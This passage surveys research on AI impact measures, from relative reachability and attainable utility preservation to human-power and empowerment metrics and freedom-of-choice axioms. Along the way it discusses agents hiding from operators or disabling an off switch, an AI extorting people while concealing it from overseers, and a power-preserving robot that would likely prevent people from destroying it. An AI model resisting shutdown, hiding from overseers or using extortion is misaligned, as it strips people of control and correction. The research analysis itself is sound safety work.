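The kitchen example shows how a description acts as a set of weights. In the four-state version, the egg is whole or broken and the record is stored or deleted. Suppose each state with a whole egg has a weight of 0.45 and each state with a broken egg has a weight of 0.05. Breaking the egg then removes two states with a combined weight of 0.9. Deleting the record removes one whole-egg state and one broken-egg state, with a combined weight of 0.5. These are the scores from the original 20-state model, so counting its 20 states equally is the same as weighting whole-egg states nine times as heavily as broken-egg states in the four-state version.

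The conversion also works in the other direction. A designer who wants one state to count three times as much as another can split it into three, provided the agent can move freely among the pieces, and then count everything equally. Leaving a feature out gives it a weight of 0. A count is therefore neutral only relative to a description, and someone who looks only at the formula will see equal weights however the description weights the states. A commenter on *Reversible changes* made a similar point, that a vocabulary which makes some preferences impossible to express is already a partial choice among preferences. Armstrong agreed, and also notes in *Simplified preferences needed* that such choices can be hidden in a model's assumptions and cause problems when those assumptions are wrong.

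Choosing how to describe a state can take less information than specifying everything people value. A hospital engineer can decide to model patients' records and ignore the positions of eggs without a theory of what makes a life go well, and people who disagree about much else would probably make the same choice. Krakovna thought that a description built from features relevant to people might make explicit weights unnecessary, though nobody had tested this.

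But an engineer usually chooses a description for other reasons and doesn't notice the weights that come with it. Suppose an engineer adds an allergy field with ten possible entries to the patient's record in the original model, so that the robot can plan meals. The record now has eleven possible values, including "deleted", and the score for deleting it rises from 0.5 to 0.91, just above the egg's score.

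## Whether a measure can be neutral, safe and useful at once

A neutral count of losses could fail even if everyone agreed on how to describe the world, so that no weights could enter through the choice of features. Two losses may look identical in the description but matter very differently to people. Researchers argued about this in 2018 and 2019, mostly in online comment threads, after Alex Turner published a list of requirements for impact measures. Turner later withdrew the list.

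One requirement was that a measure be "value-agnostic", meaning an agent can calculate it without knowing what people care about. The share of initially reachable states that are still reachable meets this requirement, but a neural network that compares two states and outputs how much "bad change" has happened between them does not.

Turner's first reason was that an impact measure is most useful when an AI system has the wrong values, so a measure that relies on learned values could fail just when it is needed. The second was that a measure that reliably took account of values would already solve the problem of aligning AI. If it also showed which changes were good, a designer could drop the task reward and have the agent optimise the measure instead. This second reason applies only to an ideal measure. A hospital's list of records that must not be deleted also reflects values, but protecting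 those records is not enough to run the hospital.

### Shah's three-way conflict

Rohin Shah, the alignment researcher who led the toy-train experiments, objected that Turner's list did not require the AI to be useful. Shah suggested adding a deliberately weak requirement that the measure by itself rule out every scenario in which humanity goes extinct, while still letting AI do most of the things people already used it for. Shah doubted that a measure could meet even this requirement without some information about values.

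As the exchange went on, Shah reduced the doubt to a conflict between three properties:

- objectivity, which means that the measure doesn't depend on human values;
- safety, which means that it prevents every catastrophic plan;
- usefulness, which means that the AI can still do useful things.

Shah believed that no measure could be neutral, safe and useful at once, but acknowledged that this was unproven. Shah did not think the argument was strong enough that everyone should accept it, but did think that anyone proposing a measure should explain why the argument didn't apply. In March 2019 Shah repeated the claim in a milder form, expecting a strong trade-off between usefulness and the other two properties.

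Shah used an example to show that a penalty can meet nearly all of a list of safety requirements and still make the agent useless. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 point from its task and earns 0 by doing nothing. Every action except doing nothing carries a penalty of 2. Acting scores at most 1 − 2 = −1, so the agent never acts. The penalty needs no information about values, and the agent never causes a catastrophe. To penalize bigger changes more, a designer can add any other impact measure to the 2.

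Shah thought this penalty failed only Turner's requirement that a measure rest on a natural, crisply defined idea. Turner replied that the requirement was there for a reason, but was also considering adding one about usefulness. Shah answered that "anything other than inaction has an impact" is arguably a natural idea. People can disagree about whether it is, but an agent that never does anything is plainly useless.

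Any two of the properties are easy to combine, at least in theory. The constant penalty is neutral and safe. A penalty of 0 for everything is neutral and useful, but it prevents nothing. A penalty equal to the true harm of each action would be safe and useful if someone could write it down, but it would depend entirely on human values.

### The argument step by step

Shah's example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. If people had valued human superiority at games above everything else, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. The program and its moves would have been the same, so how could a measure with no knowledge of values permit AlphaGo in one case and forbid it in the other?

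Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. For anything an AI might do, people could have held values that would make it a catastrophe.
2. A neutral measure gives the action the same score whatever people value.
3. To be safe, the measure must forbid the action in the case where it is a catastrophe, so it also forbids it in the case where it is harmless.
4. This applies to every action, so the AI can do nothing.

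The hospital robot illustrates the third step. Suppose two hospitals use identical robots, and each robot again stands to gain 20 points by deleting a file. In one hospital the file is a patient's only record, and in the other it is a list of old canteen menus. In both models, the file is either "stored" or "deleted", so deleting it scores 0.5. As before, a β above 40 prevents the deletion, but it does so in both hospitals, and any lower value allows it in both.

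The argument is valid if "safe" means safe under every set of values that people could have held. But a designer only needs a measure that is safe under the values people actually have, and AlphaGo was not a catastrophe under those. To reach the same conclusion about the real world, Shah needs a different premise, that people's actual values make some actions catastrophic which a neutral measure cannot distinguish from harmless or necessary ones. Examples can count for or against this claim about people. Shah did say that the Go case was only an illustration of how much impact and value can differ.

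### Whether real catastrophes look different

Stuart Armstrong has illustrated the first step with an AI that has four outputs. Three of them each turn on one light, which is green, red or blue. The fourth either starts a nuclear war or turns on a yellow light, and the developers can't remember which. To someone who hated yellow lights enough, the war would be the low-impact option. Armstrong agrees that this would be a very stupid preference, so he concludes that a measure needs some definition of a reasonable one. A commenter was less worried, because programming language researchers often get decent results on problems that nobody can solve in every case.

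Turner thought that real catastrophes destroy the ability to pursue many different goals, while harmless events don't, so a measure can detect catastrophes without knowing anyone's goals. An AI that wins at Go leaves people able to do everything they could do before. Turner added that they can even beat it later, for example by switching it off. The measure succeeds if people can recover from whatever the AI does.

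Turner developed this reply in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (TurnTrout, 2020), conceding that tying a shoelace would be a catastrophe for an agent that valued only universes in which nobody had ever tied one. But human goals are not so delicate. Much of what people care about adds up across places and times, so a bad event in one place doesn't stop them from making things better in another. They also tend to care more about how the world is than about its exact history. As long as people have energy, resources, time and competence, they can build a better future.

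This answers the Go example well and explains why neutral counts sometimes work. Things that matter to people often support many of their plans, as the patient's record did when the model included enough medicines. Michael Cohen made a similar point in a comment on Armstrong's post. Losing something expensive to replace sets back every plan that needs it by roughly the cost of replacing it, so a measure that tracks many possible goals can penalize that loss more than the loss of something cheap. If people really had prized human victory at Go above everything, much of their economy would probably depend on it, and the same measure might reflect its importance.

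Turner also said he had not yet seen a terrible outcome with a low objective impact, and he asked critics to name one. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a gradual loss of control. In his scenario, increasingly powerful AI makes the world change faster and become more complicated. People understand less and less of it and have to rely on AI to achieve anything, until they can no longer choose their own future. Christiano asked in what sense this involves a higher objective impact than the AI's intended work of helping people manage a rapidly changing world.

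Turner replied that a good measure would limit how much each system could change the world, and would ensure that the combined impact of many systems didn't exceed the sum of their limits. That would slow the process down, but many small limits can still add up to a large one. If each of 10,000 systems is allowed to remove a ten-thousandth of the options people started with, together they are allowed to remove all of them.

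### Harms that leave every option open

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, offered a more realistic goal of the same form as "never lose at Go". People might want AI never to cause extreme suffering, including in computer simulations. Many people would give up a great deal to prevent torture, which few would do to protect human supremacy at board games.

A neutral count can fail to register suffering. If the hospital robot puts a patient through an hour of agony that leaves no injury or memory, every state that was reachable before is still reachable afterwards. Without discounting, the agony therefore scores 0, the same as moving the egg.

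A designer could respond by adding history to the description, with a yes-or-no feature for whether the patient has ever been in agony. The robot can't turn a "yes" back into a "no", so causing the agony would then score 0.5. But if the description is meant to be neutral, the designer has no reason to include that piece of history and leave out others. If the description also includes whether the robot has ever rung the breakfast bell, the first ring scores 0.5 as well. And a second hour of agony scores 0, because the answer is already "yes".

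Turner treated suffering inside an AI's own computations as a separate problem, because the mathematical models in use do not count an agent's reasoning as part of the world it affects. For other suffering, Turner thought it more likely that people want as little as possible than that they want it never to occur. If the goal were "never", a single instance in the distant past would have partly ruined the universe for good.

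Dai replied that a superintelligent AI could cause far more extreme suffering than anything in history, so there is still a lot to lose. People may also want to avoid being responsible for it. In a later comment on TurnTrout's post, Martín Soto thought that a past event could lower the value of the whole universe, and gave the Holocaust as an example. The future can still get better, but the loss may be so large that later good can hardly outweigh it.

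Dai and Soto have the stronger argument here. If suffering adds up, as Turner suggests, enough of it is a catastrophe even if no single instance is, and it need not remove any options. Turner's answer therefore rules out the word "never" but does not answer the objection. Turner partly accepted this, saying that preventing temporary harms was a bonus and not the main purpose of an impact measure. Dai found that odd, because temporary harms are side effects too, and most people had understood impact measures as a way to avoid harmful side effects.

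They also discussed whether an AI might use suffering for extortion. Turner's measure penalizes large changes in what an agent can achieve. Turner expected this penalty to deter extortion, because people would switch the agent off and it could then achieve almost nothing. Dai suggested that the AI could extort one group of people and force them to hide it from whoever controls the switch. Creating extreme suffering might also require very little physical change.

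Shah had a different worry about relying on the off switch. Under Turner's proposal, an action can score higher because people would dislike it and react, so its score partly reflects their values. Shah welcomed the extra safety, but pointed out that a measure becomes less neutral as it depends more on this effect. If the effect turned out to be strong, Shah would call the method value learning.

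### Irreversible acts that people need

A cautious designer might accept a less useful AI that avoids anything that could be a huge, irreversible loss by somebody's standards. Turner argued this way about the bucket of water, saying the robot could go around it. Armstrong agreed about that robot but objected that the general policy would rule out every action. Sometimes the robot must kick the bucket over, and only people's values distinguish those cases from the ones where it must not.

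In the same discussion, Krakovna pointed out that a designer can adjust the penalty to suit the task. If the robot has to put out a fire on the other side of the pool, a low penalty lets it kick the bucket on the way. Armstrong accepted this. Lowering the penalty makes the AI more useful, but the designer has to decide that the fire matters more than anything the robot might destroy to reach it, which is a value judgement.

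The problem is worse when every available choice is irreversible. Turner discussed such a case with AXRP (2021), in which an agent must keep moving forwards through a branching tree and every turn closes off the branches it didn't take. Suppose two branches of the same shape lead to four endpoints each, and a patient survives only at the four on the left. Either turn gives up four endpoints, so a neutral count gives both the same score. Turner expected impact measures to have a lot of trouble wherever an agent must quickly make irreversible choices that depend on what people really want. They should do better where the agent can wait safely until somebody corrects it.

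Useful work can also carry risks that a neutral measure can't separate from its benefits. Shah's example was designing a robot to care for elderly people. The design might help somebody else build a dangerous AI, so a strict enough measure would forbid it. Shah suspected that any setting loose enough to allow the design would also allow a catastrophic plan for some other task. Shah made this claim only weakly, and Turner thought it too early to conclude that nobody could fix the measure. Turner warned that it is often hard to tell "it can't be done" from "I don't see how to do it". Turner had worked on the measure for just two months, and earlier predictions that problems with impact measures were insoluble had turned out wrong.

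### Giving up strict neutrality

By 2019 Krakovna no longer thought that impact measures had to be neutral. In a reply to Armstrong, Krakovna wrote that it was enough if they needed less information about human preferences than a full account of what people value would require. Armstrong agreed completely. People with very different values can agree on what counts as a low impact, so a measure needs only the values they share.

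Krakovna went further in the 2021 AXRP interview, saying that it was probably impossible to build an impact measure both value-agnostic and useful in the intended way. Krakovna credited the point to Shah and "pretty much" agreed with it. Krakovna also thought that neutrality was not especially important, since a designer can put information about preferences into the description of states, the weights on options, or both. Krakovna was unsure whether this would be any easier than teaching an AI human values directly. One possible advantage was that people would find the agent's goals easier to understand if the part about avoiding impact was separate from the rest.

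Turner kept more of the original hope. In the interview with AXRP, Turner said one merit of the goal-based measure was that it seemed to preserve an agent's ability to pursue the right goal without telling it what that goal was. The agent's only hint was that doing nothing would preserve this ability. But Turner had also once suspected, with low confidence, that designers might have to choose two out of three: large effects, no fixed way of dividing up the world, and few or no assumptions about values. This resembles Shah's conflict, but it leaves room for a neutral AI that does small, useful things.

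Neither version of the claim has a proof. Turner had also become less optimistic about using impact measures to control very powerful AI, partly for a reason unrelated to neutrality. If developers can choose how much impact to allow, competition will push them to allow more, and only one developer has to allow too much. In October 2024, Turner wrote that the work had not yet mattered for advanced AI. It might one day help language-model agents recognise when to check with a person before a highly consequential action, but simply asking them to check might be enough.

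### Preventing only what nearly every goal would regret

A designer can keep a measure neutral by requiring less of it. TurnTrout calls an event an objective catastrophe if it destroys the ability of many different agents to get what they want. For example, if an asteroid destroys the Earth, people can no longer live good lives, trout can no longer survive, and an AI can no longer build red cubes. The definition covers agents that might exist as well as those that do, so breaking a fish tank destroys a fish's ability to live there even if the tank is empty.

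Turner suspected that most catastrophes for people damage their ability to achieve goals in general, not only their ability to get what they value. Suppose an event traumatises every human being so badly that nobody can find any value in life, but leaves trout and machines unharmed. The traumatised people would also lose the ability to build red cubes, or even to look reliably at blue things.

Shah's argument doesn't rule out a neutral measure with this narrower aim. The argument started from the claim that any action would be a catastrophe under some set of values. Under the narrower aim, a shoelace-hater's values count for little, because nearly every other goal can still be achieved after a shoelace is tied. A measure could therefore forbid the asteroid and allow the shoelace without any information about which goals people have. Shah liked the narrower aim when reviewing Turner's post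 for a newsletter, and thought researchers should mainly try to stop AI from causing catastrophes intentionally, without also trying to guarantee that it never makes a mistake.

The narrower aim fits one theory of how AI becomes dangerous. Turner's conjecture, which gives the post its name, is that the best way to pursue a badly chosen goal tends to be catastrophic because it involves taking power from everyone else. An AI that wants paperclips has no desire to harm people, but it needs the resources they use. If that is right, most of the danger comes from losses that would make nearly any goal harder to achieve. Turner later put the probability of the conjecture at 70%. The conjecture doesn't cover an AI that values harming people for its own sake, or one that mismanages a power grid and accidentally triggers a nuclear war.

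Commenters on the post questioned the aim itself. Charlie Steiner pointed out that a powerful agent told only to avoid objective catastrophes still has an incentive to take control away from people, which is nearly the worst thing it could do to them under that rule. Turner replied that the category was meant as a way of thinking about the problem, not as something for an agent to optimise around. Andrew Jacob Sauer observed that even the asteroid is not bad by every standard people care about, since it prevents all future torture. Surviving in torment could be much worse for people than dying, but a count of lost abilities may rank death as the worse outcome.

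What counts as "nearly every goal" also depends on which goals are listed. If the list gives equal space to every possible arrangement of air molecules, most of its goals concern air, and the results again depend on the description. A designer who lists only goals that people might recognise has already used some information about values.

Even with a good list, the narrower aim does not rule out most everyday harms. Deleting one patient's record ruins very few of the goals that anyone might have, so a rule against objective catastrophes would allow the hospital robot to do it. One participant in the debate over impact measures concluded that an AI that was safe only in this sense would be unsuitable for ordinary jobs, such as inventing a better widget. People would have to reserve it for preventing much larger disasters, where they might accept the lesser harms.

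## Counting attainable goals instead of states

An event is an objective catastrophe if it ruins many goals. A designer can measure ordinary losses in the same way, by counting the goals that remain attainable. In the hospital model, the egg's position accounts for most of the states, but hardly any plan depends on it, while many plans depend on the patient's record. Counting attainable goals might therefore rank the record above the egg without anyone having to say that the record matters more.

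### Random goals as stand-ins for the right one

In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli developed the goal-based measure that Turner defended in the debate with Shah. They picture the design of an AI system as a repeated exchange in which the designers write a reward function, the agent pursues it, and the designers correct their mistakes. The correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed something that the correct reward function depends on, such as an expensive machine in a factory. The agent should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the correct reward function, even though nobody has written it yet.

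Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions alongside its task. For each one, the agent learns the attainable utility, which is the total discounted reward it could expect if it pursued only that function from now on. The penalty for an action a in state s is

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q(s, a) − Q(s, noop)|

where the sum runs over the auxiliary functions and Q is the attainable utility after acting or after doing nothing. The agent divides this by its total attainable utility after doing nothing, multiplies the result by a constant λ, and subtracts it from the task reward. Relative reachability is a special case, in which each auxiliary function rewards the agent for being in one particular state and only decreases count.

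Turner and colleagues penalize increases in attainable utility as well as decreases. If an agent expects its operators to switch it off, hiding from them raises its attainable utility for nearly every goal. A penalty on decreases alone would not discourage hiding.

In the experiments, the researchers drew the auxiliary functions at random, giving each state a reward between 0 and 1, so the functions contained no information about what the designers wanted. The agent normally used 30 of them. If attainable utilities for different goals were unrelated, they would have expected to draw an enormous number before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects", but five were enough. They conclude that attainable utilities tend to rise and fall together. For example, spilled paint hinders every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine hinders every goal that needs one of its products.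 The goal the designers intended is probably among those affected, even if it is not one of the auxiliary functions.

The agent failed one of the five tests, in which it should have let its operators switch it off. It failed because the penalty compared the two choices only one step ahead, while the benefit of disabling the switch came later. The tests also took place in small gridworlds with few features that nobody would care about. They show that random goals can protect the right goal in such a world, but not that using random goals keeps trivial features from affecting the penalty.

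The hospital model is a harder test. Suppose each of its 20 states gets a random reward between 0 and 1, and the value of a goal is the reward in the best state the robot can reach and stay in. With n reachable states, the average value over all such goals is n/(n + 1).

| Action | States still reachable | Average attainable value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 0.952 | 0 |
| Delete the record | 10 | 0.909 | 0.043 |
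| Break the egg | 2 | 0.667 | 0.286 |

Breaking the egg now counts as more than six times as bad as deleting the record, up from just under twice as bad under relative reachability. Random rewards over states depend on how those states are described, just as a direct count does, and here they make the ranking worse. A better ranking requires goals that involve using things.

### Replacement cost and the heirloom

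Such goals might help because a loss counts for more if the thing lost is hard to replace and many goals need it, a point Michael Cohen made in the comments on Armstrong's bucket post. Cohen was very unsure whether attainable utility preservation works this way in practice.

Suppose the list has 1,000 goals, each worth 1 at the start. Of these, 400 require a bucket of water, and one other requires keeping these exact molecules in the bucket. As before, refilling the bucket takes two steps, rebalancing the salts takes 100, and γ is 0.99. If any water will do, the kick lowers the value of each of the 400 goals by 2% and destroys the one about molecules, so the average loss is about 0.009. If the 400 goals depend on a factory that needs the balanced salts, each loses 63% of its value and the average loss is about 0.25. The loss is therefore about 28 times as large for the industrial water as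 for ordinary water, and the robot can calculate this without knowing which goals anyone holds.

The water from the husband's last bath scores 0.009, the same as ordinary water. A neutral list includes the goal of keeping these particular molecules whether or not anyone has that goal, so the widow's attachment adds nothing to the list, and it doesn't make any other goal harder to achieve. Any heirloom that is useless for other purposes will cause this problem, because nothing can replace it for the goal of keeping it, while an easily obtained replacement serves every other goal.

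Armstrong made a similar objection to random goals. They may or may not concern the exact molecules, so the robot may protect a bucket that nobody wants or kick one that somebody treasures. According to Krakovna, a designer must choose whether the auxiliary goals draw on information about human preferences. If they do, the measure can distinguish the buckets but is no longer neutral. If they don't, it is not guaranteed to distinguish them. Turner called Krakovna's summary cogent, but thought the more important disagreement was about what an impact measure is for.

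Replacement cost still improves on counting states. It works for hospital records, machinery, clean water and most other things that people share and use, but not for things that somebody values for their own sake.

### Measuring what people can attain

Attainable utility preservation measures what the agent can do, which may differ from what people can do. Suppose the hospital robot encrypts the patients' records and keeps the key. The robot can still use the records for every purpose it could before, but the doctors can't.

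In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) measure people's abilities directly. In their model, a goal is a set of states in which some condition holds, such as all the states in which the patient is on the right medicine. The robot has a list of possible goals for each person, but doesn't know or guess which one the person has. It does have a model of how the person would behave while pursuing each goal, including mistakes, habits and social norms.

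For each goal, C is the discounted probability that the person would attain it if they pursued it. If the goal already holds, C is 1. Otherwise it is the discount factor times the expected value of C in the next state, and it is 0 if the world ends without the goal being met. A person's power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sum runs over the person's possible goals. The exponent ζ (zeta) controls how strongly the measure favours reliable goals over uncertain ones.

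Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from seven axioms. One of them, neutrality, requires I to depend only on how many possible goals have each value of C, not on which goals they are. If two goals swap probabilities, I stays the same. Economists use similar conditions when they rank sets of options by the freedom they offer.

The neutrality axiom rules out weighting goals by importance, so staying alive counts the same as having the egg on the left of the shelf. It also rules out weighting goals by how many people hold them. The measure cannot account for similarity between goals either, so four nearly identical goals count as much as four unrelated ones.

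The following values use ζ = 2 and no discounting. The paper requires some discounting, but the pattern is easier to see without it.

| Goals a person could attain | Σ C² | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 8 for certain | 8 | 3 bits |
| any 4 of those 8 for certain, the others never | 4 | 2 bits |
| 8, each with probability 0.5 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 4, each with probability 0.5 | 1 | 0 bits |

Suppose four of the eight goals concern a patient's recovery and the other four concern which of four cups the patient drinks from. A robot that makes recovery impossible reduces the patient's power from 3 bits to 2, and so does a robot that breaks the cups.

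Four goals that a person can each achieve with probability 1/2 give 0 bits of power, the same as one certain goal that the person can't avoid. This is because the measure gives more weight to reliability, which requires ζ to be greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham choose ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. If a person can bring about any of k outcomes for certain, their power is log₂ k. If each outcome has probability 1/k whatever the person does, their power is −log₂ k, the same distance below zero.

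The logarithm also corrects a fault in relative reachability. Suppose every combination of whole and broken vases in a row of ten is a possible goal that somebody could attain with certainty. Each break halves the number of attainable goals and so reduces power by exactly 1 bit, which means the tenth vase counts as much as the first. Under relative reachability, breaking the tenth added less than 0.001 to the score. The equal weighting follows from another axiom, which requires power to add up across parts of the world that don't affect each other.

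Under the same axiom, the order of events no longer matters in the hospital example. If each of the 20 states is a possible goal, deleting the record loses 1 bit whether the egg is whole or broken. But breaking the egg loses 3.32 bits, so the measure still ranks the trivial loss above the serious one.

### Adding up across people

Heitzig and Potham are neutral between goals, but deliberately not between distributions of power. They combine the power of different people as follows:

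P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

Here the sum runs over people, and a larger ξ (xi) gives more protection to those with the least power. If two people have 1 bit each and ξ is 1, P is 0. If one of them falls to 0 bits while the other rises to 10, P drops slightly below 0. No gain to the second person would make up for the first person losing their last choice. This is a value judgement about fairness, which the authors defend as a way of protecting minimal individual rights. They then combine P over time and across uncertain futures in ways that favour steady and predictable power.

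Their robot would usually choose actions that keep this long-term total high. It would not always choose the highest-scoring action, because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power. In small mathematical models, they show that such a robot would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying an irreversible command. If people give the wrong command 10% of the time and their discount factor is 0.99, the robot asks once. It never refuses indefinitely, because people could then never attain the goal behind the command. It would also limit the number of choices it offers, because people make more mistakes when they have more options.

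A less comforting result is that the robot, though it would mostly let people pause it, would probably prevent them from destroying it, because people would then permanently lose the goals they can attain only with its help. A count of attainable goals treats the loss of a useful machine like any other irreversible loss, even when people have decided they want to be rid of it.

These results come from models with a handful of states and actions. Heitzig and Potham leave larger tests to a later paper.

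### Influence over things that nobody wants

Empowerment, which Krakovna and colleagues contrasted with relative reachability, measures an agent's control without using a list of goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in 2005 as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to future states. This is the most information, in bits, that the agent could convey to an observer through the effects of its actions. In a deterministic environment, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different courses of events the agent could bring about. Because it involves no goals, empowerment may seem the most neutral measure of a person's power.

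Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare it with the measure based on attainable goals. They link the two by way of goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about the goal a person is pursuing from what happens. They prove that

B ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

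B is a lower bound on goal revelation, calculated from I, and it rises as I rises. If people attain their goals reliably, an observer can usually tell from the result which goal someone was pursuing, so high power guarantees some revelation. Directed information measures how much the person's actual behaviour influences events. It is at least as large as goal revelation because a goal can affect events only through the person's actions. Empowerment is at least as large as directed information because it is the maximum of directed information over every way the person could behave.

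The floor assumes that no course of events satisfies two goals and that the observer initially considers all the goals equally likely. If a person can attain any of eight goals for certain, B is 3 bits, and it falls to about 0.6 bits if only four of the eight are attainable.

None of the guarantees holds in the other direction. In one of their examples, a person has four possible goals and three steps to act, and a robot decides what the person's controls do. The robot can connect them to a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals. If it does, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives eight choices per step and 512 possible sequences. Empowerment is therefore 9 bits, although the person can't attain any goal.

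Alternatively, the robot can freeze the switches and let the person attain whichever goal they choose. The person can attain one of four goals at one of three steps, or do nothing, for 13 possible courses of events, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximizes empowerment would therefore choose the useless board, whose advantage grows without limit with more switches or steps.

This is the egg problem again, with switches in place of egg positions. Leaving out a list of goals is still a choice about what to count, because the measure then counts every difference a person could make, including those nobody wants to make. In the same example, I is 2 bits when the person can attain all four goals and falls without limit when they can attain none, so it ranks the two arrangements correctly.

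Goal revelation has a different fault, which is that it can stay high when a person can no longer attain their goals. Suppose a person has two possible goals and a control panel that produces the intended result 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both. An observer learns 0.9 bits on average. If someone swaps the wires, so that an attempt at either goal produces the other, and the person keeps pressing the same buttons, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, because each result still identifies the person's goal. The chance of attaining either goal has fallen from 90% to zero, but a robot rewarded for goal revelation would have no reason to fix the wiring.

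A real person would probably notice the swap and press the other button. The example holds behaviour fixed, so it applies best where people cannot learn from their mistakes, such as when they make a one-time, irreversible choice. The measure I is neutral about which goals matter, but it still depends on whether people get the result they were trying for.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person chose once from eight actions, each with its own random probabilities of leading to five outcomes. Each outcome was a possible goal. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor B 0.274.

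The best state often depended on the measure used. The same state ranked highest on empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of the environments, and on goal revelation and B in 41.8%. The differences were usually small, since the state with the highest B was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. But the researchers note that their setup favours agreement, because it contains no useless switches and no swapped wires. Larger gaps are likely where a system offers people many choices unrelated to anything they want.

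### Who chooses the list of goals

The measure based on I gets the switches right because none of the four goals concerns them, and someone had to choose those goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a different list of goals gives different numbers, and they don't consider goals outside the list.

Heitzig and Potham's one requirement for the list, which they call coverage, is that every state must belong to at least one goal. Many different lists meet it. In one version of the hospital model, the robot can give the patient one of nine medicines, but only if the record exists. For this version, each of the following lists meets the requirement and has 11 goals, and people can attain all 11 for certain at the start.

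| Goals on the list | Loss from breaking the egg | Loss from deleting the record |
|---|---|---|
| egg whole, egg broken, patient on each of nine medicines | 0.14 bits | 2.46 bits |
| egg in each of nine positions, egg broken, patient on any medicine | 2.46 bits | 0.14 bits |

The two lists give opposite rankings, and the neutrality axiom allows both, because it applies only once the list exists. Whoever writes the list can make something count for more by dividing it into several goals, just as a modeller can by dividing it into several states.

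Adding goals to the list can also make a loss look smaller. Suppose a person has eight difficult goals, each with a 25% chance of success. Their power is −1 bit. If the list also includes 64 brightness settings for a lamp, each of which the person is certain to attain, their power is 6.01 bits, although they can do nothing they couldn't do before. If the robot then makes all eight difficult goals impossible, their power falls only to 6 bits.

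Heitzig and Potham acknowledge the problem in an appendix, where they warn that error or manipulation could cause distortion when some goals come in many more variations than others. They also call for independent attempts to break the whole approach, since a convenient list of goals could lead to wishful thinking. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot that maximizes people's power could itself game the choice of goals. They say they study this failure and a possible repair in a companion manuscript, which does not seem to be public yet.

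The list of goals could come from a language model, which has learned about typical human goals from large amounts of text. Heitzig and Potham expect this to work without data about any particular person, and to reduce the risk from mistaken beliefs about what individuals want. It should also keep most trivia off the list, since people seldom write about the exact position of an egg. But the list would contain a lot of information about human values, and a goal that people discuss in great detail might appear in many versions and so be counted many times.

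Another way is to make every state a goal, so that the list of goals follows from the model of the world. Heitzig and Potham suggest this in the same appendix, and it means a computer no longer needs to add up the goals one by one. But the measure then depends again on how the modeller describes states. In the 20-state hospital model, breaking the egg loses 3.32 bits. If the modeller records 90 egg positions instead of nine, the loss rises to 6.51 bits, while the loss from deleting the record stays at 1 bit.

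In an earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) argued against using single states as goals. They thought single states were too specific for a complex world, and that a list of them would work poorly when someone refined the model. They preferred to use broader events that people might want.

Another problem is that counting goals still gives the heirloom little weight. If a list has 1,000 goals that people can attain for certain, losing the one about the husband's bath water lowers the measure by 0.0014 bits. A designer could add more goals about keepsakes, but would first have to decide that keepsakes deserve more weight.

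### A changing prior over goals

Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course between their approach and assistance games, in which an AI system starts out uncertain about what a person wants and learns from interacting with them. The robot would start with no information about people's goals and update its beliefs as it observed them. It would then replace the equal sum with an expected value:

I = log₂ Σ p(g) C(g)^ζ

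where p(g) is the probability that the robot currently gives to goal g.

Suppose there are eight goals, all attainable with certainty. If the robot considers them equally likely, losing any four counts as a loss of 1 bit. Now suppose the robot comes to believe that recovery is the patient's goal with probability 0.65, and gives each of the other seven a probability of 0.05. Losing recovery and three others then counts as a loss of 2.32 bits, while losing four of the others counts as a loss of 0.32 bits. The measure is now a weighted count that depends on which goals are lost, so it no longer satisfies the neutrality axiom.

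Updating the prior can protect the heirloom. If the robot sees the widow move the bucket somewhere safe and raises the probability of her goal from 0.001 to 0.2, losing the water counts as a loss of 0.32 bits. Updating also makes padding the list of goals less effective, because 64 brightness settings that nobody seems to want would together receive little probability.

How neutral the measure remains depends on how quickly the robot learns, and unlearns when people change. Heitzig and Potham describe a range from a robot that only preserves people's power to one that only assists with their apparent goals. A robot that learned slowly might not notice the widow's attachment to the bucket before kicking it. One that learned quickly would protect the bucket sooner, but it would also soon stop protecting options she had shown no interest in, including some she might want later.

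## The same question in the economics of freedom and in environmental law

Economists argued over whether to weight options before AI researchers took up the question. They wanted to compare how much freedom different menus give a person, where a menu is a set of options from which the person will choose one. Judging a menu by its best item doesn't measure this freedom. *Evaluating Opportunities When People are Uncertainty Averse* (Gekker and Piggins, 2009) gives the example of someone who prefers steak to all other food. Judging by the best item ranks a steak-only menu above a menu of monkfish, lamb, risotto and salad, even though the steak-only menu leaves the diner nothing to choose.

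### Three axioms that force a count

Pattanaik and Xu (1990) ranked menus by the freedom of choice they offer, and set three axioms for any such ranking. In their notation, A ≽ B means that menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B, A ≻ B means that it offers more, and A ~ B means that the two offer the same.

- Indifference between no-choice situations: {x} ~ {y}. Any two menus with a single item offer the same freedom, whatever the items are.
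- Monotonicity: {x, y} ≻ {x}. A choice between two items offers more freedom than one of them alone.
- Independence: A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}, for any x on neither menu. Adding the same new item to both menus doesn't change how they compare.

The ranking must also be transitive, so if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Pattanaik and Xu proved that the only ranking of finite menus that meets all these conditions is by number of items, a principle they called "naive".

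Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2004), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, give a proof that works upwards from small menus to large ones. For menus of two items, compare {tea, coffee} with {juice, water}:

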